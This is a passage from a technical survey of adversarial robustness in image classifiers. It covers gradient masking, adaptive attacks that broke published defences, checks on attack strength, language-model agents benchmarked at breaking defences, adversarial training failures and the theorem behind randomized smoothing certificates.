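Other evidence can bound the gap. If a second attack B finds a higher risk, the obscurity to A is at least L̂(B) − L̂(A). If a verifier proves that the risk is at most U, the obscurity to A is at most U − L̂(A). In the example of 100 images, the first attack found a risk of 0.40, adding the second raised the estimate to 0.44, and the proofs capped the risk at 0.60, so the obscurity to the first attack is between 0.04 and 0.20. For many networks no useful proof is available, and the only way to learn about obscurity is to build a better attack and see how far the accuracy falls.

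### Stronger attacks on five defences

Uesato and colleagues first judged, by reading, whether the designers' evaluation of each defence would have found adversarial examples if the model had any. For four of the five defences below, they thought it would not have. They then ran stronger attacks on 1,000 random images for each defence except PixelDefend, which was so slow that they used only 100.

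| Defence | Dataset and ε (L∞) | Accuracy in the original type of evaluation | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% |

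PixelDefend uses a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to replace each input with a more probable image nearby before classifying it. Its designers considered a gradient attack on the whole system impractical because the gradient vanishes as it is propagated back through the long replacement procedure. The strongest attack they used instead took one gradient step on the undefended classifier. SPSA avoids the vanishing gradient because it needs only the model's outputs. Uesato and colleagues note that the computation PixelDefend requires also hides errors, since a longer search might have caused even more images to be misclassified.

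The guided denoiser, a neural network that cleans images before classification, won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks made without knowledge of it. For its "white-box" test, in which the attacker has full access to the model, the designers computed adversarial images for the classifier without the denoiser. But the denoiser has usable gradients. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, and the attack succeeded on every image. The designers' attack failed because it targeted the classifier alone instead of the combined network they were defending.

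A detector based on PixelDefend's generative model had the same weakness. With a threshold that rejected 1 percent of ordinary images, it caught 99.7 percent of the images that PGD had altered, but it caught none when the attackers added the image's estimated probability to the quantity that PGD maximized.

Uesato and colleagues suspected every defence except adversarial training, which trains a model on images that an attack has altered. SPSA found almost no errors that PGD had missed, so combining the two attacks would lower the 47 percent accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

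### How gradients stop being useful

Gradient masking usually means that a model's gradients don't help an attacker, whether or not adversarial examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and traces it to three causes.

Athalye and colleagues call gradients shattered when they are missing or wrong. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become six ones and four zeros. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, even though a slightly larger change flips a digit and may change the label. Numerical problems have the same effect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence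 that took the exponential of its scores and then the logarithm. In exact arithmetic the two operations cancel, but on a computer they made the gradients unstable, and the attack succeeded once they were removed.

The second cause of failed attacks is randomness in the defence. If a defence resizes the image at random or switches off random units, an attack based on the gradient from one run may fail on the next. The original evaluation of one such defence, stochastic activation pruning, used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each of many steps and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

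Third, gradients can vanish or explode in very deep computations, as in PixelDefend. Athalye and colleagues avoided this by running the real defence on the forward pass and, on the backward pass only, treating the cleaning step as if it returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. This attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9 percent, close to the result Uesato and colleagues obtained with a different attack. The same method works for JPEG compression, and replacing the row of digits with a smooth approximation works for thermometer encoding.

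The 2018 study covered nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All were claimed, without proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, kept 55 percent accuracy on handwritten digits under attack. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute their robustness claims.

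Combining a masking defence with adversarial training could make a model less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80 percent under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone kept about 50 percent in the same comparison. The combined model had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

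Evaluators can also miss errors when they use a transfer attack, which computes adversarial images on one model and tries them on another. The attack works only to the extent that the two models are similar. Using the same architecture isn't enough, because two networks that start training from different random weights can end up differing greatly internally. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. If a defence claims 45 percent robust accuracy and a transfer attack leaves 60 percent, the attack hasn't tested the claim.

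An attack can also miss errors because of how it is implemented. *AttackBench* (Cinà et al.) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Only a few clearly outperformed the rest, and they were not the ones papers normally use.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose designers had tried such an attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, they tried to break thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences.

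Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences, most of which added no robustness over a baseline model. When they contacted the designers, all but one replied and accepted that the attacks worked. The thirteen were not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues chose each to illustrate a different idea. However, they report every defence they selected, so the perfect record is not the result of leaving out failed attacks.

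The successful attacks used existing techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. They were usually gradient steps on a better-chosen loss. Many designers had taken an "adaptive" attack that broke an earlier defence and used it on their own without modifying it.

One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to make gradients useless to attackers. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input changes which units survive and makes the scores jump. Along a line through an image, the loss is a series of short plateaus, and the gradient describes only the plateau where it is measured. With adversarial training added, the designers claimed 50.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image at each step,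 and accuracy fell to 0.16 percent after 100 steps.

Another defence detects adversarial images by adding random noise and watching how the scores respond. It works against standard attacks because PGD produces images about which the model is abnormally confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images so close to the decision boundary that noise easily flips the label. The designers reported catching 71.4 percent of adversarial images at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise. The classifier mislabelled all of these images and the detector flagged none, although it does flag some ordinary images.

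*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes several cases of gradient masking reported since 2020. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. That year, Kassis and colleagues also showed that defences which clean images with diffusion models collapse once the evaluator computes the gradients correctly and samples their randomness enough times. Talluri also mentions an attack by Guo and colleagues that found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

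### Checks on the attack

An evaluator can detect a faulty attack by looking for results that a properly working attack could not produce. Most of the checks below come from Athalye and colleagues.

The best white-box attack is at least as strong as any black-box attack, which uses at most the model's outputs, because anyone with full access to the model can also run every black-box attack. If a black-box attack finds more errors than the white-box attack in an evaluation, the white-box attack has missed some. The thermometer paper itself reported such a result, with 67 percent accuracy on images transferred from another model and 80 percent under its own white-box attack.

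With an unlimited radius, accuracy must fall to zero, since the adversary may then replace the image with a picture of something else. The evaluator therefore knows the true answer in advance, which is unusual, and any remaining accuracy means that the attack has missed errors. One of the thirteen defences of 2020, a classifier built from generative models, failed a version of this check in its designers' own tests, where attacks didn't bring its accuracy on handwritten digits to zero even at ε = 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that radius lets the adversary turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. If the classifier gives the square a single label, that label can be right for only one of the ten digits, so at most roughly a tenth of the images could be robust.

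Evaluators should raise the number of attack steps until accuracy levels off. If accuracy is 60 percent after 40 steps and 45 percent after 400, the 40-step attack missed errors that exist, and the 400-step attack may have too. The original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, and Tramèr and colleagues note that restarts alone can often lower accuracy by 10 percent or more. Athalye and colleagues object to limits on the attacker's computation, because making each adversarial example take ten seconds to find instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

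Three further checks follow the same logic. An attack with many steps should find more errors than one with a single step; otherwise, it has probably become stuck. Testing 100,000 random points in the perturbation set should not find an error where a gradient attack found none. A much larger ε should produce many more successes, because the larger set contains the smaller one and many more points.

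A failed check shows a fault in the attack, but the model may still be robust. On Madry and colleagues' digit classifier, for example, Square Attack found errors that AutoAttack's gradient attacks had missed, though most of the robustness was real as far as anyone can tell.

### Why a clean result proves nothing

Except for the unlimited-radius test, these checks compare an attack with another attack or with a longer run of itself, so they cannot reveal errors that both miss. The unlimited-radius test has a known answer, but it concerns errors far from the image, and an attack that finds those may still miss closer ones.

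In the three-class network from the previous section, the attack that maximizes cross-entropy at ε = 0.3 ends at the corner (−0.2, −0.3), where the label is still correct, and misses the error at (−0.2, 0.3). One large step from the original input and a gradient-free search on the same loss both end at the same corner, and extra steps don't change the result. With an unlimited radius, the attack succeeds because moving far enough in that direction raises class B's score above the correct class's.

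The attack first succeeds at a radius of about 0.32, but the nearest error is at 0.25. For every ε between those two values, the attack finds nothing even though the input is not robust. Random points would find the error here, since the mislabelled triangle covers 1/72 of the square at ε = 0.3. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and the corresponding region can be far too small for 100,000 random points to hit.

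Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear red flags in the evaluation of the noise-based detector, partly because its paper reported little beyond the detection rates, but they still reduced its detection rate to zero. The designers' own attack had failed because maximizing its loss led to images that the detector was built to recognize. The gradients weren't the problem, and the designers had even averaged over the noise. Athalye and colleagues say their own list may not cover every case of masking.

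### Automated checks in Auto-ART

Running all these comparisons by hand takes time, and Talluri's open-source framework, Auto-ART, automates some of them before it starts the expensive attacks. It computes three signals:

- the average length of the loss gradient at the test images, which triggers above 0.1
- the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results, which triggers above 0.15
- the sensitivity of the gradient to small random noise in the input, which triggers above 0.1

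If at least two signals trigger, Auto-ART reports probable masking and changes its mix of attacks. On a large network, computing the gradient signal takes about three seconds, while running the full AutoAttack takes an hour and a half.

Talluri reports that the screening caught 92 percent of 12 set-ups with known masking. Without the gradient-length signal the rate fell to 67 percent, and without the comparison of white-box and black-box attacks it fell to 83 percent. These rates are less impressive than they look because Talluri chose the gradient-length threshold to reach at least 92 percent on those same 12 set-ups. A fair test would use masked models that were not used to set the threshold, along with enough unmasked models to measure how often the screening raises a false alarm.

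The choice of the main signal is also odd. A long gradient means the loss is steep, as it is for many models that are simply easy to attack. Of ten ranked CIFAR-10 models, the gradient signal picked out the two with the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 60.27 and 43.21 percent. Talluri takes this as consistent with unreliable gradients, but one would also expect it if those two models were just less robust. Vanishing gradients are short, so a model like PixelDefend could pass the first test easily, and Auto-ART would then flag it only if both other signals triggered. Talluri acknowledges that the signal is less informative for models with non-differentiable parts and that the thresholds may need recalibrating for other data.

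### Language models as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since each has to fit its defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this work language-model agents can do. These agents can read files, write and run code, and use the results to decide what to try next. Each agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within a fixed L∞ radius of the originals.

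Of the benchmark's 75 defences, 51 are real research code and 24 come from a self-study course whose teachers rewrote published defences to be as short and clear as possible. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to below half of the clean accuracy.

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
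| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models perform almost equally well on the exercises, but on real code the newer one breaks more than twice as many defences. An earlier version of the paper by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported how far a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got in attacking the 51 real defences. The model got 31 of them to run in a usable form, computed gradients for 22, found a working one-step attack on 13 and succeeded with a PGD attack on 11. It therefore failed on 20 defences before it could test their robustness. None of the models tested in the earlier version of the paper broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because they kept calling functions that the outdated library doesn't have.

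The agents failed for a different reason when the gradients existed but did not guide the attack towards errors. Carlini and colleagues report that the model never found the right fix in those cases. One agent replaced a non-differentiable defence's gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which let the software run but was useless for finding errors. Putting the published attack on a defence into the model's context did not noticeably help.

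Not all of the 63 percent of real defences that survived the ensemble are robust, because an agent that can't run the code learns nothing about the model. Even a perfect attacker might not score 100 percent, because the collection includes some adversarial training, and the benchmark doesn't count a model as broken if it keeps more than half of its clean accuracy under every attack.

Defences are also hard to reproduce from their published code. Carlini and colleagues spent a few hours on each of 211 papers that described a defence and linked to code, and could reproduce only 46. For most of the others, the published accuracy may be the only estimate anyone will make, and it comes from the designers' own attack.

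The agents in the table ran on models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are much better at working with unfamiliar code, where most of the failures began, so 37 percent is probably a lower bound on what agents can do now. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) write general attack algorithms for language models instead of breaking one image defence at a time.

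## Adversarial training and the score it optimises

Adversarial training has survived the stronger attacks that broke most other defences. It trains a network on images that an attack has just altered, so it optimises the network's score under that attack. But an attack gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk. A falling training loss can therefore mean that the network is becoming robust, or that the attack is getting worse at finding errors.

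### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network, that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial risk in place of that average:

minimize over θ: E[ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x′; θ), y) ]

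The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging change to each image, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that withstand it. The loss ℓ is usually cross-entropy. If some weights brought this objective close to zero, no attack within the perturbation set could fool the network on more than a few images.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network, so adversarial training uses an attack instead. One training step runs as follows:

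1. Draw a batch of labelled training images.
2. Attack each image, using the network's current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start, with ε = 8/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered images with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.

With seven attack steps, each update takes about eight forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

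We can work through adversarial training by hand on the linear classifier from the first section, which has weights (3, −4). Suppose the image is (0.6, 0.1), which gives a score of 1.4, and a positive score is correct. At ε = 0.25 in L∞, the attack moves the image to (0.35, 0.35), where the score is −0.35 and the cross-entropy is 0.88. One update on the attacked image with a step size of 1 changes the weights to about (3.21, −3.79). This raises the worst score in the perturbation set to about −0.21 and lowers the loss to 0.80. After two more updates the worst score is positive, so no perturbation in the set causes a misclassification.

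Step 3 holds the altered images fixed, although the worst changes depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the exact maximum, because a step against the gradient at that point then lowers the maximum too. Neither condition holds here, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on experiments in which the loss on altered training images fell steadily. But that loss was measured on images the attack found, so its fall alone doesn't show that the true maximum fell too.

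### Why a lower bound is a risky target

For any weights, an attack reaches a loss no higher than the true maximum, so

loss under the attack = adversarial loss − shortfall of the attack

where the shortfall is never negative. Under the 0-1 loss, the shortfall is what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. Training lowers the left-hand side, and it can do so either by lowering the adversarial loss or by raising the shortfall. An upper bound would be a safer target, since pushing it down to 0.1 would force the true loss to 0.1 or below. (Some training losses mix attacks with proved upper bounds for this reason.)

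Suppose the adversary can change only one number, by up to 1 in either direction. The loss is 0.5 at the original input. To the right, it rises to 0.6 at a change of 0.1, then falls to 0.1 at the far end. To the left, it falls to 0.3 at −0.2, then rises to 3 at the far end. At the original input the loss increases to the right, so an attack that takes one full-sized step ends at a loss of 0.1, while the true maximum is 3. If training used this attack, a network with this loss surface would look almost perfect. PGD with small steps and random starts would find the maximum in about 40 percent of runs, the ones that start to the left of −0.2.

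*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes two global minima of single-step training. In one, no nearby input has a high loss. In the other, which the paper calls degenerate, the linear approximation behind the attack fits the network's loss so badly that the attack returns harmless images. Even undefended networks classified these images easily. The attack was now producing weaker examples, so the trained network had done more than memorize how to resist one attack's output.

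### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes little compute because the attack has only one step. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with several versions of FGSM at ε = 8/255 and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
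| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. The network gains some robustness at first, then loses all of it within about one epoch (one pass through the training data). PGD attacks on the training images show the same loss, so *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the failure as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training data.

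In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one collapse in robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 percent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. Until then, the loss reached by PGD had never been more than 5 percent higher on average than the loss reached by FGSM.

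The shape of the loss explains the collapse. If the gradient is the same everywhere in the perturbation set, a single step finds the exact maximum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this using the cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. They found the same pattern in a network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

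Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that it exposes the network to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every change pushed to a corner of the L∞ ball, which removes most of the variety, and robust accuracy stayed about the same (50.64 percent against 50.48). They argue that a random start helps by making the average change smaller, because a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. Shrinking the FGSM step to 7/255, with no randomness, gave 45.35 percent, close to the 45.60 percent with a random start.

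The random start prevents the collapse only at smaller radii. At ε = 10/255, robust accuracy falls to zero even with the version that Wong and colleagues recommend, and the same happens at larger radii to training with two PGD steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a penalty that keeps nearby gradients aligned. It prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 tests, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

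Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 100 batches to examine the collapse more closely. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 percent, while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent. Clean accuracy rises because the training attack has stopped working, so the network is effectively training on ordinary images.

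Pan then interpolated linearly between a running average of the weights, which was still robust, and the collapsed weights. Along this path, the training loss changed by at most 7.5 percent, but robustness fell by 69 to 77 percent. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapse because the training loss does not counteract the drift. This is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, in which accuracy against the training attack doubled, so the collapse seemed to lower the loss. Pan's training uses label smoothing, which keeps the loss well above zero even for confident correct answers and may make the path look flatter than it would otherwise. On either account, the training loss does not prevent the collapse.

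Weak checks also miss the collapse, during which accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86 percent. As a remedy, Pan measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images after each epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best value. Two of four runs collapsed without this safeguard and none of four with it, though Pan notes that four clean runs are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53 percent. In one collapsed run, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared, so the safeguard would not have caught it.

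### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also fail when the attack is working properly. In robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network throughout training with ten-step PGD. Accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8 percent, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and had fallen to 48.6 percent by the end. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, it fell from 37.3 to 14.5 percent. Ordinary image classifiers usually improve or hold steady when they train for longer.

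An evaluator can tell the two failures apart by running a strong attack on the training images. After catastrophic overfitting, the attack succeeds on both training and test images, because the training attack had been missing errors on both. After robust overfitting, the network largely withstands the attack on the training images but not on the test images. Accuracy under attack also falls suddenly to near zero in the first case, whereas it declines gradually in the second. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a network protected from the sudden collapse still declined slightly with longer training, and concluded that the two problems need separate solutions. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) suggests that they may share a mechanism, since in both cases the network loses features common to several classes.

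A simple remedy for robust overfitting is to keep the weights from the best point in training. With this change alone, plain PGD training reached 56.8 percent robust accuracy, matching the 56.6 percent reported for TRADES, a later method that was supposed to be a clear advance. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, it dropped to 49.4 percent, so much of its apparent advantage came from when its designers had stopped training. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point for this comparison on the test set, which slightly inflates the result, but using a separate validation set avoids this.

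### Why adversarial training has held up

Most networks adversarially trained against multi-step PGD have not fallen to better attacks as other defences have, even though the training objective rewards attack failure as much as robustness. There are three kinds of evidence that their robustness is largely real.

Later attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of adversarially trained networks very little. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8 percent accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network under 20 steps of PGD. Two years later, the multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues reduced this only to about 44 percent, while many other defences of the period fell to zero or close to it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that accuracy on this network differs by only 0.07 points across the three strongest attacks. It also warns that some attacks may be overfitted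 to the network because researchers have tested new attacks on it so often. Overfitting would make those attacks less informative about other networks, but it gives no reason to think that they have missed errors on this one.

PGD also reaches similar losses from different starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many points far apart in the perturbation set, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients. All 100,000 runs could still miss a rare, isolated peak, as they acknowledge, and the conjecture doesn't cover errors that only other methods could find.

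The most direct evidence comes from exact verification, which is possible for small networks. Wong and colleagues trained two small digit classifiers against attacks at ε = 0.3 and used an exact verifier to check them at ε = 0.1.

| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps | 97.66% | 96.7% |
| FGSM with a random start | 97.53% | 96.8% |

PGD missed errors on less than 1 percent of the images, so it closely approximates adversarial risk for these two networks at this radius. The result is weaker evidence for large networks on photographs, where the loss surface may be less regular and nobody can run the same check.

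Misleading gradients are less likely to defeat a multi-step attack during training, because the attack recomputes the gradient after every step, but they still can. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a module that rescales a network's internal signals and trained the network against ten-step PGD. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.12 to 58.66 percent under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28 to 47.28 percent under AutoAttack. Over two thirds of the apparent gain thus disappeared under the stronger test, even though the researchers had designed the module to keep its gradients usable.

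### Current scores

RobustBench, the public ranking that scores models with AutoAttack, excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimization loop at test time, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. In 2021, its top entries all used variants of PGD training, with additions such as extra training data, early stopping and weight averaging.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the scores of all 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking, the newest from 2024. The last column below gives the average loss of clean accuracy compared with an ordinary network of identical architecture, where a published figure exists.

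| Dataset and perturbation set | Models | Mean clean / attacked accuracy | Most robust model, clean / attacked | Mean clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% / 53.44% | 93.6% / 75.28% | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% / 76.36% | 95.51% / 87.28% | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% / 32.12% | 75.13% / 44.78% | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% / 46.69% | 78.80% / 62.12% | 8.52 points |

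For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best accuracy under attack has risen from about 44 percent for the 2017 network to 66.56 percent in 2021 and 75.28 percent now. Even the current best network misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack, and it classifies most of those correctly when they are unaltered.

Much of the progress comes from larger networks and more data. With plain PGD training, the fairly small ResNet-18 still reaches only about 44 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. In Pan's comparison, averaging the weights over the course of training raises this to 50.49 percent, and Pan's guarded single-step method reaches 50.45 percent in roughly half the training time of PGD.

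### The cost in clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.3 percent clean accuracy, 7.9 points lower than the 95.2 percent that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. That gap is almost exactly the average Bunzel finds for the 41 CIFAR-10 models that can be compared with an ordinarily trained model of the same architecture. When models without an exact match are compared with a similar architecture instead, the comparison covers 96 models and the average gap is 7.59 points. None of the 96 equals its ordinary counterpart in clean accuracy. The average gap grows to 12.01 points when all 98 models are compared with the best ordinary classifier of any design, which scores 99.5 percent, but part of that gap comes from differences in architecture.

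The matched figures probably understate the loss of accuracy somewhat, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models used extra training data and most of the ordinary networks they are matched with did not. The ordinary networks' scores also come from many different papers and training recipes, so Bunzel suggests evaluating both kinds of network under a single protocol.

Robust models can also be accurate on clean images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.65 percent clean accuracy, six points above the average of the whole group, because they also tend to have the largest networks and the most data. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues, whose theoretical analysis finds it inherent, and Pang and colleagues, who argue that a better definition of robustness could remove it. Robustness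 is difficult partly because the network has to separate whole balls around the images instead of single points, which takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

### Why these networks are hard to certify

An adversarially trained network can have good accuracy under attack but almost no certified accuracy, like the CIFAR-10 network in *CTBENCH*. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points that the attack reaches, whereas a proof has to cover every point in the perturbation set. Most verifiers do this by bounding how much each unit's output can vary, but the training objective does not keep those bounds tight.

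Exact verifiers have a related problem with ReLU units that can switch on or off within the perturbation set. Training for easy verification can keep the number of these units small, but plain adversarial training has no term that reduces it, and the large networks it needs have many units. Wong and colleagues could verify their digit classifiers at ε = 0.1, but the problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time at ε = 0.3 or for their networks on any larger dataset. Croce and colleagues add that certified robustness is often far below a model's real robustness when the model was not trained for certification. RobustBench therefore reports only accuracy under attack.

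## Randomized smoothing and how it certifies a radius

Randomized smoothing avoids the difficulty of verifying large networks by replacing the original classifier with a smoothed version. It adds random noise to the input many times, counts the labels that the network returns and derives a certificate from the counts. Because it needs only the network's outputs, it works for any network that is practical to run thousands of times per image.

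### The smoothed classifier

Take any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often gives to noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P[ f(x + η) = c ], with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here η is Gaussian noise, which adds to each number in the input an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The designer chooses σ, the noise level, in advance. The probability in the formula is the share of the vote that class c would get if f labelled infinitely many noisy copies.

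After a small change to x, the new cloud of noisy copies overlaps almost entirely with the old one, so the votes can't change much. The noise is also far larger than the changes it protects against. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an L2 length of about 28, while the certified radii at that noise level stay below 2.

Lécuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee of this kind using differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about one person's data. Their radius was smaller than it needed to be. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the votes alone.

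### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that f gives class A to a share of at least p_A of the noisy copies of x, and that no other class gets more than p_B, which is no larger than p_A. Then g(x + δ) = A for every change δ whose L2 length is below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the top class has 84 percent of the vote, the prediction cannot change within a distance of about σ, and with 97.7 percent it cannot change within about 2σ. The theorem holds for any f, including a random one.

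To prove the two-class case, fix a change δ and suppose we know only that the base classifier f gives A a share p > ½ of the votes at x. Adding δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. Among all base classifiers that give A the share p at x, we find the one that gives A the smallest share at x + δ. If A still has a majority at x + δ under that classifier, it has one under every base classifier with share p at x, including f.

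Each point z has one probability density under the cloud around x and another under the cloud around x + δ. The second divided by the first is

exp( [ 2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖² ] / 2σ² )

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of δ. This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Points far behind x count for a lot in the vote at x and for very little in the vote at x + δ. The worst classifier therefore gives A everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and gives the other class everything in front of it. Any other classifier with the same share p has to swap some region behind the boundary for an equally probable region in front. The ratio is higher in front, so the swap can only raise A's share at x + δ. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for telling two hypotheses apart.

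It remains to find where the boundary lies. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, so a share p falls behind the boundary when the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. Moving the cloud forward by ‖δ‖ brings its centre that much closer to the boundary, and A's share becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). That is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, the boundary lies 0.64 ahead of x. A change of length 0.3 leaves A with at least 75 percent of the vote, and only a change of 0.64 or more could cost it the majority.

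With more than two classes, the runner-up also occupies a half-space in the worst case, at the far end in the direction of δ. As the cloud moves in that direction, A's share of it falls and the runner-up's rises, until the two are equal at distance R.

### In what sense the radius is tight

The worst-case classifier in the proof is a possible base classifier. So for any δ longer than R, some f has exactly the observed vote shares but gives a g(x + δ) other than A. No method that uses only the vote shares can therefore certify a larger ball, or any larger set that contains the ball.

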